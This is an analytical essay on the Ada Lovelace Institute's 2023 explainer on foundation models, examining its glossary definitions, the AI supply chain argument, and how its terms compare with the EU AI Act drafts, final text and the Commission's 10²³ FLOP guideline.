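# The Ada Lovelace Institute's explainer "What is a foundation model?" (2023)

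## What is the explainer, and why was it written?

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *What is a foundation model?* is an explainer and glossary of AI terms, aimed mainly at people who work on technology policy and regulation. The institute, a British research body that studies how data and AI affect society, published it on 17 July 2023. A foundation model is an AI model trained on a very large and varied body of data. Its developer or other companies can then adapt it to many tasks. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the chatbot ChatGPT at the time, is one of the main examples in the text.

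By the summer of 2023, people were using several terms for this technology. In April the UK government had announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce. EU legislators were arguing over "general-purpose AI", and much public discussion was about "generative AI". *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of a workshop, notes that people often use "foundation model", "large language model" and "generative AI" interchangeably, although the differences are "significant, if imprecise". The institute chose "foundation model" as its core term and tried to explain how the others relate to it.

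### The institute, the author and the document

The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust that funds research on social policy, set up the Ada Lovelace Institute in early 2018 and still funds it. ITPro's *Ada Lovelace Institute appoints first board members* put the initial grant at £5 million over five years. The founding partners included the Alan Turing Institute, the Royal Society, the British Academy, the Wellcome Trust and techUK, the British technology industry's trade association. On its *Our funders* page, the institute also thanks the Arts and Humanities Research Council, Luminate and the Health Foundation for additional money, and says its funding keeps it independent of government, universities and companies. The research council is a public body, however, so the institute is not entirely independent of government financially. Independence matters for a glossary like this because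 companies and governments coined or spread some of its terms and have an interest in how other people use them.

The explainer's web page doesn't name an author. *Artificial intelligence* (Gajjar, 2023), a briefing for the UK Parliament by the Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology, credits the explainer in its references to "Jones, E.", that is, Elliot Jones, a researcher at the institute. The credit is probably right, because the briefing also lists Jones as an external reviewer, so he had a chance to correct it. According to his AI Standards Hub profile, *Elliot Jones*, he specialises in the evaluation and use of foundation models, particularly in the public sector. The explainer uses "we" throughout, though, and colleagues may well have contributed.

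The explainer is long for its type, with a stated reading time of 38 minutes. The main text goes through the terms one by one and then describes the supply chain, meaning the companies and people that make a model, build on it and use it. One table pairs foundation models with applications built on them, and another lists generative tools that serve a single purpose, such as Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. A third table is the glossary, with 29 entries from "artificial general intelligence" to "upstream". It has a column for each term's origin and context, but the institute filled this in for only a handful of entries, mostly the disputed ones.

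In July 2024 the institute replaced the supply chain diagram. The new version adds "affected persons", people whom an AI product affects whether or not they use it, and marks the development, pre-deployment and deployment stages. As of October 2024 the page recorded no other revision, and its table of applications still listed Google's chatbot as Bard, a name Google had dropped that February.

### From a model to an application

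Training produces a model, which is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, with a procedure for turning an input into an output. The AI system, or application, is the whole product, including parts such as a chat window and user accounts. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) explains that a model in isolation lacks things like a user interface or a connection to hardware, which somebody has to add before it can be used as an AI system. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021), the Stanford University report that gave these models their name, likewise describes the foundation model as only one component of an AI system, though an increasingly important one.

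In the explainer's example, GPT-4 is the foundation model and ChatGPT is an application that OpenAI built on it. Duolingo built another application, Duolingo Max, a paid version of its language-learning app in which GPT-4 plays a character for the learner to talk to and explains why an answer was right or wrong. If GPT-4 makes errors with the Spanish subjunctive, they can appear in both products, and Duolingo cannot fully fix them because it does not control the model. A confusing lesson designed by Duolingo would affect only Duolingo Max.

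Lawyers care about this boundary because they need to know whom to hold responsible. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) illustrates this with the Italian data protection authority's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. The authority acted against the application, but part of its complaint concerned the personal data OpenAI had collected to train the underlying model, GPT-3.5. OpenAI made both, so the authority had one company to deal with. A similar complaint about Duolingo Max would have involved two companies, one with the product and another with the training data. The same paper finds that regulators and standards bodies have produced many fairly well-developed definitions of "AI system" but have paid much less attention to "AI model", which causes practical problems once a law gives separate duties to the makers of each.

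A foundation model is first pre-trained. The developer takes an enormous quantity of text, images or both and has the model predict parts of it from the rest. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of filling the gap in "I like ___ sprouts". This is called self-supervision, because the original text already contains the right answer and nobody has to label the data by hand. The expense of labelling had limited earlier methods. Without it, and with faster chips and a design called the Transformer that makes good use of them, developers could train far larger models. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters and its successor, GPT-3, had 175 billion. GPT-3 could also attempt a new task from just a written description, called a prompt, though OpenAI had neither specifically trained it to do so nor expected it to.

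After pre-training, a developer fine-tunes the model by training it further on a smaller, more specialised set of data, which is much cheaper than starting again. One of the explainer's examples is BioBERT, which a laboratory at Korea University made by adapting Google's language model BERT to biomedical text. Fine-tuning can also change how a model responds. Gajjar describes how OpenAI fine-tuned the ChatGPT models with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others, to reduce false or harmful answers.

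The Ada Lovelace Institute says that the applications in its table use foundation models "with 'fine-tuning'". That is probably too strong, because a company can build a product on an unchanged model by sending it suitable instructions with every request. The Stanford report had already treated prompting as a way of adapting a model. A regulator might reasonably ask less of a company that only writes prompts, because it has not altered the model.

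How much an outside company can do also depends on how the developer releases the model. Some models stay inside the company, as Google DeepMind's Gato did. Others, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, are available through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests over the internet to computers running the model and receive the output. API customers may be able to fine-tune the model, but they cannot fundamentally modify it. With an open release, such as that of the language model BLOOM, anyone can download some or all of the model, then change and redistribute it under the terms of a licence. Models with similar capabilities may be released in different ways. Stable Diffusion and OpenAI's DALL·E both generate images from text, but Stable Diffusion's developers released it openly, while OpenAI offered DALL·E through an API.

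With either kind of release, a flaw in the model can spread to everything that other people build on it. This is the institute's main reason for thinking that foundation models may need regulatory attention of their own. OpenAI can correct GPT-4 on its own computers and every customer gets the correction, but nobody can recall the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded.

### Where the names came from

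The Stanford report appeared in August 2021 and had more than a hundred authors, most of them connected with the university's new Center for Research on Foundation Models. They defined a foundation model as any model "trained on broad data (generally using self-supervision at scale)" that people can adapt to "a wide range of downstream tasks". Their examples were BERT, GPT-3 and CLIP, a model that connects images with text. Neural networks and self-supervised learning were already decades old, but they thought the scale and the way people worked had changed. By 2021, they said, nearly all the best language software was adapted from one of a few models and inherited that model's defects.

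The report has a short section on the choice of name. Bommasani and colleagues rejected "pretrained model" and "self-supervised model" because those terms describe a technique and would not convey to outsiders why it mattered. They found "language model" too narrow. They also rejected "general-purpose model" and "multi-purpose model", which convey that one model can serve many tasks but not the models' "unfinished character and the need for adaptation". They chose "foundation" because a foundation is something other people build on, and to suggest that a bad one endangers the whole building. They added that they could not yet tell whether these foundations were trustworthy.

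The people who popularised "foundation model" had considered a term very close to the EU's and decided that it missed the point. Two years later, the institute told its readers that foundation models are "also known as" general-purpose AI. The terms differ in emphasis, since "general-purpose" describes what a finished thing can do and "foundation" describes an unfinished thing's place in a chain of production. For a model like GPT-4, both terms refer to the same thing, so treating them as equivalent works well enough in ordinary conversation.

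The term "general-purpose AI" came from EU lawmaking. It was rare before work began on the AI Act, according to *Operationalising the Definition of General Purpose AI Systems* (2023). It entered the negotiations in November 2021, when the Slovenian presidency of the Council proposed leaving most such systems outside the law (Open Future, *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope*, 2021). "Generative AI", meaning AI that produces text, images or other content, became widely known after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Gajjar (2024) writes in *Artificial Intelligence* that the release pushed AI into "a global limelight".

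### Why a definition matters in regulation

People define AI for different reasons, and a definition that suits one purpose can be poor for another. In *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, Matthijs Maas, who studies the law and governance of AI, separates three purposes. Researchers who want to build AI need definitions that describe their field and its goals from the inside. People who want to study AI's effects need definitions that describe it from the outside, including its makers, users and consequences. People who want to regulate AI need legal wording that covers the right things and nothing else.

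A statutory definition determines which products a law covers and what powers an agency has. Courts in many countries also read legal terms according to their ordinary meaning, which, as Maas points out, may differ from what specialists mean by "frontier AI" or "advanced AI". Drawing on work by the legal scholar Jonas Schuett, Maas writes that a good legal definition should be neither too broad nor too narrow, and should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible. These requirements can conflict. For example, a numerical threshold is precise but becomes outdated.

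Maas calls the resulting failure "governance misspecification", in which a law targets a feature as a proxy for what worries legislators, but the feature doesn't reliably match that concern. In the 1990s, US export controls defined a "high-performance computer" by its speed, starting at 195 million theoretical operations per second. As ordinary computers got faster, officials had to update the threshold six times within a decade. The Outer Space Treaty of the 1960s banned placing nuclear weapons "in orbit". The Soviet Union then developed a weapon that would travel through space without technically going into orbit.

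The Stanford definition mainly serves Maas's first two purposes. The Stanford researchers wanted to name a change in how people build AI and study its consequences, so they didn't need to set limits on "broad data" or "a wide range". A regulator deciding whether a duty applies to a particular model would need those limits. Maas nonetheless thinks "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI system" suit policy better than older terms like "artificial general intelligence", since some versions of these systems already exist and the terms connect naturally to the supply chain, where lawmakers have to assign responsibility.

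The explainer's intended readers include people drafting rules, but the Ada Lovelace Institute did not offer them statutory language. It wanted policymakers, companies, journalists and the public to have enough shared vocabulary to notice when they were talking past each other. It also wanted to settle its own usage, and its later project page, *Evaluation of foundation models*, repeats the explainer's choice of core term almost word for word. The institute called the terminology "contested" and "socially constructed", and said it had not "solved the terminology issue". It asked readers to treat the explainer as "a snapshot in time" because it expected the language to change quickly.

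## How does the explainer define the terms, and do its definitions fit together?

The explainer defines most of its terms twice, once in the main text and once in the glossary, and the two versions often differ. One reason is that the Ada Lovelace Institute took many glossary entries from elsewhere. The definition of "foundation model" comes from Stanford, that of "general-purpose AI" (GPAI) from a European Parliament draft of the AI Act, and that of "generative AI" from a website called GenerativeAI. In shortened form, the two sets of definitions are:

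| Term | Main text | Glossary |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation model | A model designed to produce "a wide and general variety of outputs", usable alone or as a base for applications | A neural network trained on broad data at scale and adaptable to many tasks |
| General-purpose AI | Another name for a foundation model | A system usable in, and adaptable to, many applications for which nobody specifically designed it |
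| Generative AI | Systems that generate content from user inputs such as text prompts | Systems that can create "a wide variety of data", such as images, video, audio and text |
| Large language model | A Transformer language model with at least hundreds of millions of parameters, pre-trained on billions of words | A system trained on a lot of text that can respond in natural language to many kinds of input |
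| Frontier model | One of an undefined and changing group of cutting-edge foundation models | One of a group of "cutting-edge, powerful foundation models" |
| Narrow AI | AI designed for one purpose and not for reuse elsewhere | A model for a specific or limited task, such as predictive text |

The institute describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task a human could, and more, and says no such system exists yet. It also quotes the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, whose much looser definition covers AI that handles "a broad range of tasks with a satisfactory level of performance". GPT-4 arguably already met that second definition.

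The explainer bases its main definition of a foundation model on *The value chain of general-purpose AI* (Küspert, Moës and Dunlop, 2023), published on the institute's website that February. The explainer cites that article's description of general-purpose AI models as "designed for generality of output" and applies the idea to "foundation models". The explainer also notes that "general" can refer to a model's range of abilities, its range of uses, the breadth of its tasks or the types of output it produces. A model may be general in only some of these ways.

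### How the terms relate

The explainer uses "GPAI" as another name for foundation models and treats narrow AI as their opposite. Frontier models are a subset of foundation models. Generative AI overlaps with foundation models, but each category includes systems that the other doesn't.

Large language models are also mostly a subset of foundation models. The Ada Lovelace Institute lists them as a type of foundation model, but also calls them the basis for most foundation models of the time. The second description fits a model like Google's PaLM-E, which adds images and a robot's sensor readings to a language model. Smaller language models can be narrow AI. The institute gives predictive text on a phone as an example of both narrow AI and what language models do.

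The frontier category is unusual because a model can drop out of it without changing. GPT-4 presumably belonged in July 2023 and no longer would. The institute says there is no agreed way to decide which models belong, and that benchmarks for general performance are hard to define. People sometimes use training compute, the amount of computation used in training, because they can measure it and it correlates roughly with capability. The institute expected this to change as training became more efficient. If developers learn to train an equally capable model with half the computation, a compute threshold that includes the older model may miss the newer one.

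### Five systems

Two of the explainer's examples are easy to classify. GPT-4 is a foundation model, a large language model and a generative model. A bank's model for predicting whether a loan applicant will default is narrow, because the bank couldn't also use it as a chatbot for customers, and it isn't generative, because its output is an estimate of risk.

StyleGAN, from the chip company Nvidia, is generative but narrow, because each trained model makes only one kind of picture. It is a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network makes images, another tries to tell them from real ones, and both improve by competing. Karras, Laine and Aila (2018), in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*, trained it on 70,000 photographs of faces. It could then produce realistic faces of people who do not exist, and a user could vary features such as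 pose and hair. The researchers reused the design for bedrooms, cars and cats, but trained a new model on a separate collection of pictures for each. The image-making network had about 26 million parameters, and training took about a week on eight graphics processors.

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, fits the Stanford definition of a foundation model very well but is not chiefly a generator of text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, pre-trained it on about 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia by hiding 15% of the words or word fragments and having the model predict them. They then added a single output layer and fine-tuned a separate copy for each task, such as judging whether one sentence follows logically from another or finding the answer to a question in a passage. The fine-tuned models gave the best results yet on eleven language tasks. Starting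 from the pre-trained model, anyone could reproduce each result within an hour on one of Google's AI chips.

However, BERT uses the words on both sides of a gap, which makes it poorly suited to writing, where the later words do not exist yet. Devlin and colleagues noted that the type of Transformer that sees only the preceding words is the type that can generate text. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still assigns BERT-type models to jobs like classification and GPT-type models to generation. BERT typically produces a label, or a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. According to *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), developers still use such models in search, including to find documents for a large language model to draw on.

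The Ada Lovelace Institute's description of BERT as "generating only text" is misleading. The explainer's table of applications is more accurate, describing BioBERT, the biomedical version, as answering questions, recognising entities and extracting relations from text. BERT also fits one of the institute's definitions of a large language model better than the other. The larger version, with 340 million parameters, is big enough for the main text's definition, but it does not hold the sort of conversation that the glossary's definition suggests.

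The explainer is right to describe generative AI and foundation models as "overlapping", because this accommodates both StyleGAN, which is generative but not a foundation model, and BERT, a foundation model that isn't generative. The Centre for Humanitarian Data's glossary entry *Foundation models*, which cites both Stanford and the institute, instead calls foundation models "a type of Generative AI model", which would exclude BERT. The workshop proceedings *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* present generative AI as the narrower category, which leaves no obvious place for StyleGAN.

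DALL·E, OpenAI's image generator, is the hardest of the five to classify. *Zero-Shot Text-to-Image Generation* (2021) describes how OpenAI's researchers converted each training picture into 1,024 units, or tokens, placed them after the tokens of its caption, and trained a Transformer to predict the whole sequence. The model could then predict a picture from a new caption. *A Comprehensive Survey of Foundation Models in Medicine* (2024) puts the training set at 250 million pairs of text and images from the internet, more than 3,000 times as many pictures as StyleGAN's faces. Bommasani and colleagues counted DALL·E as a foundation model, which seems right because it can draw a very wide range of things for a very wide range of purposes. But it produces only images, so a reader who thought "general" meant several types of output could reasonably disagree.

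The explainer's table lists DALL·E as a foundation model, but its passage on generative AI calls DALL·E an application built on top of one. The inconsistency arises partly because companies often give a model and a product the same name, as Anthropic did with Claude, which the table lists as both. Calling DALL·E an application also has some basis for the next version, DALL·E 2, because it relies on CLIP, which the Stanford researchers counted as a foundation model.

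The institute also uses DALL·E as an example of a "unimodal" model, which the glossary defines as one that takes prompts of the same type as the content it generates. But DALL·E takes text and generates images. The institute calls GPT-4 multimodal because it accepted images as well as text, but it answered only in text, and by the glossary's definition a multimodal model also generates several types of content. These mistakes don't affect whether either model is a foundation model.

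### Which inconsistencies matter

A regulator would have to check different things under the two definitions of "foundation model". The main definition depends on what the developer designed the model to do and how varied its outputs are, while the glossary definition depends on what data the developer used and whether people can adapt the model to other tasks. GPT-4 meets both definitions. BERT easily meets the glossary definition, but it meets the main one only if "a wide and general variety of outputs" includes labels and lists of numbers.

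"Designed to" is also a risky phrase in a rule, because a developer could argue that it never intended some of a model's abilities, such as GPT-3's response to prompts. The glossary's definition of GPAI avoids this problem by covering applications for which nobody "intentionally and specifically designed" the system. The two ideas are compatible, because a company can aim for generality without planning each use. But a regulator would probably do better to ask what people can do with a model than what its developer intended.

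A related difficulty is that the main definition does not mention scale, and the glossary has only the phrase "at scale", although the Ada Lovelace Institute calls the scale of data and computing "a defining characteristic" of foundation models. It says they need billions of words or hundreds of millions of images. Scale clearly matters to the concept, since a phone's predictive text and GPT-4 both work by predicting the next word, and much of the difference between them lies in the size of the model and the amount and variety of its data.

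Three months later, the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Foundation models in the public sector* (2023) said that scale defines current foundation models but that future ones may not share this property. On that view, scale is typical of foundation models but not essential to them. Küspert and colleagues had already pointed out that some smaller models released in 2022 matched larger ones in performance and generality, though even these were far bigger than single-purpose systems. An introduction can leave the point open, but a regulator has to know whether a small but widely adaptable model is subject to the rules.

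The explainer's treatment of generative AI is untidy, but this is a less serious problem. Generative AI appears under the heading "Types of foundation model", yet a few lines later the Ada Lovelace Institute warns that not all generative AI is a foundation model. The table of applications built on foundation models includes Instagram's photo filters, but the institute also says that many such filters use generative adversarial networks, which it gives as an example of older technology that doesn't depend on foundation models. Taken literally, the glossary's requirement of "a wide variety of data" would exclude StyleGAN, which the institute lists as a generative tool. Most readers will still get the right idea from the text.

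A legislator could still choose a term that doesn't fit the harm a law is meant to address. A law against deceptive fake photographs that applied only to foundation models would not cover StyleGAN, even though the institute notes that people have used generative adversarial networks for deepfakes for years. A law on generative AI might not cover a BERT-based program that sorts job applications.

The most important inconsistency for lawyers is between "model" and "system". The institute introduces a foundation model as "an emerging type of AI system" but later defines it as a model. It also says that foundation models are "also known as" general-purpose AI (GPAI), which its glossary defines as a system. The difference matters to a legislator who has to assign duties, though not to someone who only wants to know roughly what GPT-4 is. Legal writers still pair "GPAI" and "foundation models"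 loosely. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026), for example, gives its subject as "general-purpose AI ('GPAI') or foundation models".

In its defence, the institute says it was describing how people used these words, not prescribing how they should, and was also describing the social and political context. It says that many of the terms began in computer science and that other fields now use them differently. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher quoted in *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, similarly wrote that the terms lack "crisp boundaries" and arose as attempts to point to a cluster of research and systems.

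This is a good defence of including two definitions of "foundation model", because readers will meet both. It would be stronger if the institute had pointed out the conflict between them, perhaps in the glossary's column for context. But it doesn't explain some other problems. The glossary takes its definition of a pre-trained model from Nvidia, which describes one as trained "to accomplish a specific task", and a newcomer would struggle to reconcile that with a foundation model. The explainer also gets wrong what BERT produces and what DALL·E takes as input, and changing usage can't excuse these errors because they concern facts about the models.

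### Why the category matters: the supply chain

The Ada Lovelace Institute separated foundation models from other AI mainly because a fault in one can reach every application built on it. A regulator that deals only with the companies selling the applications will be asking some of them to fix problems beyond their control. The institute concludes that policymakers should regulate the original developers as well as the hosting companies and downstream developers.

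The supply chain diagram shows who these companies are. In the version in the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024), some companies gather data and others supply computing power. The foundation model developer uses both. It cleans the data, pre-trains and fine-tunes the model, adds safeguards and tests the result. A host, which may be the same company or a cloud provider, makes the model available, and application developers build products on it. Below them are the users and then the affected persons, such as patients and job applicants. According to a note, there will not always be a separate company at each layer.

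*Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023), a longer paper the institute published the same summer, illustrates the chain with recruitment software. A software company fine-tunes a foundation model through an API, using its clients' data, and sells the resulting service to employers. The original model may have learned to favour some groups of applicants over others, but only its developer can examine the original training. The applicant deals with the employer, and the employer deals with the software company. Britain's equality and data protection regulators might both have questions, and they would need information from further up the chain to answer them.

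Shared faults aren't unique to AI. Brown describes a flaw in numpy, a widely used software library, that could crash applications built with Google's machine learning software. He gives two further reasons why foundation models are a harder case. Their developers have more difficulty foreseeing how people will use them, and many more regulators have to assess those uses. Together with shared faults, these reasons make a better argument for special attention than shared faults alone.

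The explainer quotes a letter from European civil society groups which claims that any failure in the foundation "will be present in the downstream uses", but the explainer itself says only that a fault "may" affect applications or "could" have cascading effects. The weaker claim is more accurate. As the Ada Lovelace Institute later explained in its report on evaluation, companies put filters around a model to block some requests and answers, and they may fine-tune it, so a problem in one version may be absent from another. Fine-tuning can also introduce faults by overriding safety features that the developer built in. A regulator that tested only the original model would miss these faults.

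This is why duties are needed at more than one point in the chain. The civil society groups wanted obligations on the original developers, but Brown notes that they also thought the companies deploying a system were best placed to arrange human oversight and test the system for its particular use. In a briefing on the AI Act that October, the Ada Lovelace Institute (2023) recommended that both model developers and application providers tell users and affected people which foundation model a product uses. It also opposed exempting open-source foundation models.

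The supply chain argument is a reason to prefer the glossary's definition to the main one. A fault can spread because people adapt one model for many uses, and the variety of the model's outputs matters much less. By 2021 Google was using BERT in its search engine, which had four billion users according to Bommasani and colleagues. A fault in BERT could have affected a great many people even though BERT generated none of the text they read.

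## How do its terms compare with the EU AI Act, from the drafts to the law?

When the Ada Lovelace Institute published the explainer in July 2023, the EU AI Act existed only as three competing drafts. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, had published the first in April 2021. The Council, which represents national governments, agreed its own version in December 2022, and the European Parliament adopted another in June 2023. Negotiators reached an informal agreement on 9 December 2023, and the Act appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. Each text treats models like GPT-4 differently:

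| Text | Term | What decides whether something counts |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposal, April 2021 | None | No such category: duties depend on the use a provider intends |
| Council position, December 2022 | General-purpose AI system | The provider intends it to perform generally applicable functions |
| Parliament position, June 2023 | Foundation model | Broad training data at scale, design for general output, and adaptability to many tasks |
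| Parliament position, June 2023 | General-purpose AI system | People can use and adapt it for many applications that it was not specifically designed for |
| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI model | It displays significant generality and can do a wide range of tasks competently |
| Final Act, 2024 | General-purpose AI system | It is based on a general-purpose AI model and can serve a variety of purposes |

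### The three drafts

The Commission's proposal sorted AI into unacceptable, high and limited risk, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) explains. The level of risk depended largely on a system's "intended purpose". The Act keeps this idea, which Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) describes as the use that the provider sets out in its instructions, sales materials and technical documentation.

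That works well for a bank's model that predicts loan defaults, because its developer knows what it is for, but badly for GPT-3, which OpenAI was already offering to customers with no particular use in mind. If a software company turned GPT-3 into a recruitment tool, the proposal would have put the duties for high-risk AI on that company, although only OpenAI could examine the original training.

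In late 2021, the Slovenian presidency proposed leaving most general-purpose systems outside the law. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 brought them in, covering any system that the provider intended to perform "generally applicable functions", such as speech recognition, pattern detection, question answering or translation. The definition included nothing about data or scale, so a small translation program could have qualified. Systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes would have had to meet some of the requirements for high-risk AI, and the Commission would have set the details later. A provider could have avoided this by ruling out all high-risk uses in its instructions.

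OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days before the Council agreed this text. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators. Parliament had another six months to agree its position, and responded by adding "foundation model" as a legal category. Members adopted the position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the summary on the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* page.

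Parliament kept "general-purpose AI system" as a separate term from "foundation model". Fieldfisher, a law firm, quotes a recital under which a general-purpose system "can be an implementation of a foundation model". Chambers and Partners, a legal publisher, notes that Parliament moved most of the obligations that the Council had attached to general-purpose systems to foundation models. Developers of foundation models would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their training data and document their models, however their customers used the models.

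Davis Wright Tremaine (2023), another law firm, pointed out that generative uses carried further duties. A developer whose foundation model powered a tool like ChatGPT would have had to guard against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in its training data. The same duties would have applied to a company that specialised somebody else's foundation model into a generative system. They wouldn't have applied to StyleGAN, Nvidia's face generator, because it is generative but not a foundation model.

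### What the explainer took from Parliament

The explainer's glossary copies the European Parliament's definition of a general-purpose AI system word for word from the draft compromise amendments that went to a committee vote in May 2023. A footnote cites the amendments correctly, but the glossary's context column begins "Under the EU AI Act", as if the definition were already law, and it never became law in that form. The Ada Lovelace Institute updated the page in July 2024, the month the final Act appeared in the Official Journal, but changed only the supply chain diagram.

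Parliament's definition of "foundation model" set three conditions, which the explainer splits between two definitions. Parliament required a model to be trained on broad data at scale, designed "for generality of output" and adaptable to many tasks. The explainer's main text includes only the design condition ("designed to produce a wide and general variety of outputs"), and its glossary includes the other two. A model had to meet all three conditions under Parliament's definition, but a reader of the explainer could reasonably apply either of its definitions alone. BERT, Google's 2018 language model, therefore counts as a foundation model under the glossary definition. Its status is doubtful under the main-text definition, and would have been equally doubtful under Parliament's, because both include the design condition.

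The design condition probably came from Küspert and colleagues, whose article appeared three months before the committee vote, and not from Parliament.

The explainer says foundation models are "also known as" general-purpose AI, which hides a distinction that Parliament had just made important. The Parliament text it quotes defines a foundation model and a general-purpose AI system separately, with different consequences. A company that built a general chatbot on somebody else's model would have been the provider of a general-purpose system but not of a foundation model. It would have had the duties for generative uses, but not the general duties for developers of foundation models.

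### What the final law did

The final Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does not use the term "foundation model". The negotiators kept the Council's phrase "general-purpose AI" but, like Parliament, placed duties on model developers regardless of how customers use the models.

Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of a variety of downstream systems or applications, regardless of how it is released. The definition excludes models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. Article 3(66) defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on such a model that can serve a variety of purposes, either directly or inside other systems. According to Recital 97, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the notion of a model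 is "set apart from the notion of AI systems" to provide legal certainty (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 97*).

The final Act drops the word "designed" from Parliament's wording, so a developer can no longer argue that it never intended its model to be so versatile. The Act also mentions large-scale training with self-supervision only as an example of how a developer might make such a model, whereas the explainer's glossary makes broad data at scale a condition.

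The Act also defines a model by what it can do, without mentioning what people can adapt it to do. This is a larger departure from the Stanford idea than it looks, because Bommasani and colleagues had rejected the name "general-purpose" for leaving out the need for adaptation. The EU adopted both that name and a definition with the same omission.

All providers of general-purpose models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. They must also prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. Providers of open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties under certain conditions, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Ada Lovelace Institute had opposed an exemption for open-source models, so the law only partly matches its position.

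### Are foundation models only one kind of general-purpose AI?

Later in 2023, CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, published its own explainer for EU policymakers, *AI Foundation Models*. In it, CCIA Europe rejects the view that foundation models and general-purpose AI are the same thing. It presents foundation models as one very powerful kind of general-purpose AI among many, which also include "often very basic" systems for tasks such as pattern detection or translation.

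This was a fair reading of the drafts, because the Council's list of functions included pattern detection and translation, neither of which requires a foundation model. The reading holds even though CCIA Europe had an interest in the matter, since it opposed Parliament's special duties for foundation models and wanted the law to concentrate on high-risk uses.

Under the final Act, a program that can only translate is not a general-purpose AI model, because it does not display significant generality. It is not a general-purpose AI system either, because such a system must be based on a general-purpose AI model. For models, the institute's decision to treat "foundation model" and "general-purpose AI" as roughly equivalent is now closer to the law than CCIA Europe's hierarchy. The equivalence is still wrong for systems, since in the Act's terms GPT-4 is a model and ChatGPT is a system.

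CCIA Europe also described generative AI as a subtype of foundation models. The explainer was right from the start that some generative AI is narrow, and the Act takes the same approach. Its duty to mark artificial content applies to AI systems that generate audio, images, video or text, "including general-purpose AI systems", so it would also cover a product built on a narrow model such as StyleGAN.

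### The 10²³ test, worked for GPT-3 and BERT

Companies need to know whether their model has "significant generality", but the definition gives no numerical threshold. Recital 98 suggests that a model should be considered to have it if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data with self-supervision.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (18 July 2025) use training compute instead. Under their indicative criterion, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP), meaning individual steps of arithmetic, and it can generate language (text or speech), or images or video from text. The Commission singles out language because models can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason, which gives them a wider range of abilities.

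The criterion allows exceptions in both directions. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP only to transcribe speech meets the criterion, because it produces text, but the Commission would not treat it as general-purpose. The same goes for a model that only makes music. In exceptional cases, a model that does not meet the criterion can still count as general-purpose if it is actually general and competent. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they do not bind providers and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

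The Commission had proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP in its consultation that spring (Orrick, *EU Commission*, 2025). It raised the threshold to 10²³ because the examples below that figure came from academic groups and non-profit organisations, and it thought such research models were unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. So the threshold reflects both a judgement about who should bear the duties and an estimate of when models become general.

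A common rule of thumb for a language model's training compute is:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. That took 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which is about three times the threshold. GPT-3 also generates text, so it meets both conditions.

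The larger version of BERT has 340 million parameters. Devlin and colleagues trained it for a million steps, using 256 sequences of up to 512 tokens per step, so it processed at most about 131 billion tokens. This exceeds the 3.3 billion words in its training data because the model went through them about 40 times. Training therefore took at most about 6 × (3.4 × 10⁸) × (1.31 × 10¹¹), or 2.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP. The threshold is about 370 times higher. The true figure is lower, probably around 10²⁰ FLOP, because the researchers used shorter sequences for most of the training.

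BERT also fails the other half of the test, since it isn't built to generate language. The exception for unusually general models probably wouldn't help, because the Act requires a model to be capable of performing a wide range of tasks itself. Before fine-tuning, BERT can do little except fill gaps in a text, and after fine-tuning each copy does one job. The explainer's glossary requires a model to be adaptable to a wide range of tasks, which BERT is. The Ada Lovelace Institute is therefore correct by its own definition to list BERT as a foundation model, although BERT falls far outside the EU's indicative test.

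DALL·E, OpenAI's first image generator, comes closer to the threshold. It had 12 billion parameters and was trained on 250 million pairs of pictures and captions, each up to 1,280 tokens long. The Commission deliberately included text-to-image models, but two passes through that data would take only about 5 × 10²² FLOP, half the threshold.

The criterion is also stricter than the recital. The European Commission considers 10²³ FLOP typical for models with one billion parameters trained on a lot of data, but a model of exactly that size would need about 17 trillion training tokens to reach it, more than 50 times as many as GPT-3 was trained on. Training the same model on a trillion tokens, which most people would call a large amount of data, would use only 6 × 10²¹ FLOP.

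A model outside the test can still spread faults to many applications, which was the institute's main reason for wanting rules on foundation models. The Act covers some of these cases through its rules on uses. For example, a company that sells a BERT-based program for ranking job applicants has duties because recruitment is a high-risk use. But Google would not have a general-purpose model provider's duties for BERT itself.

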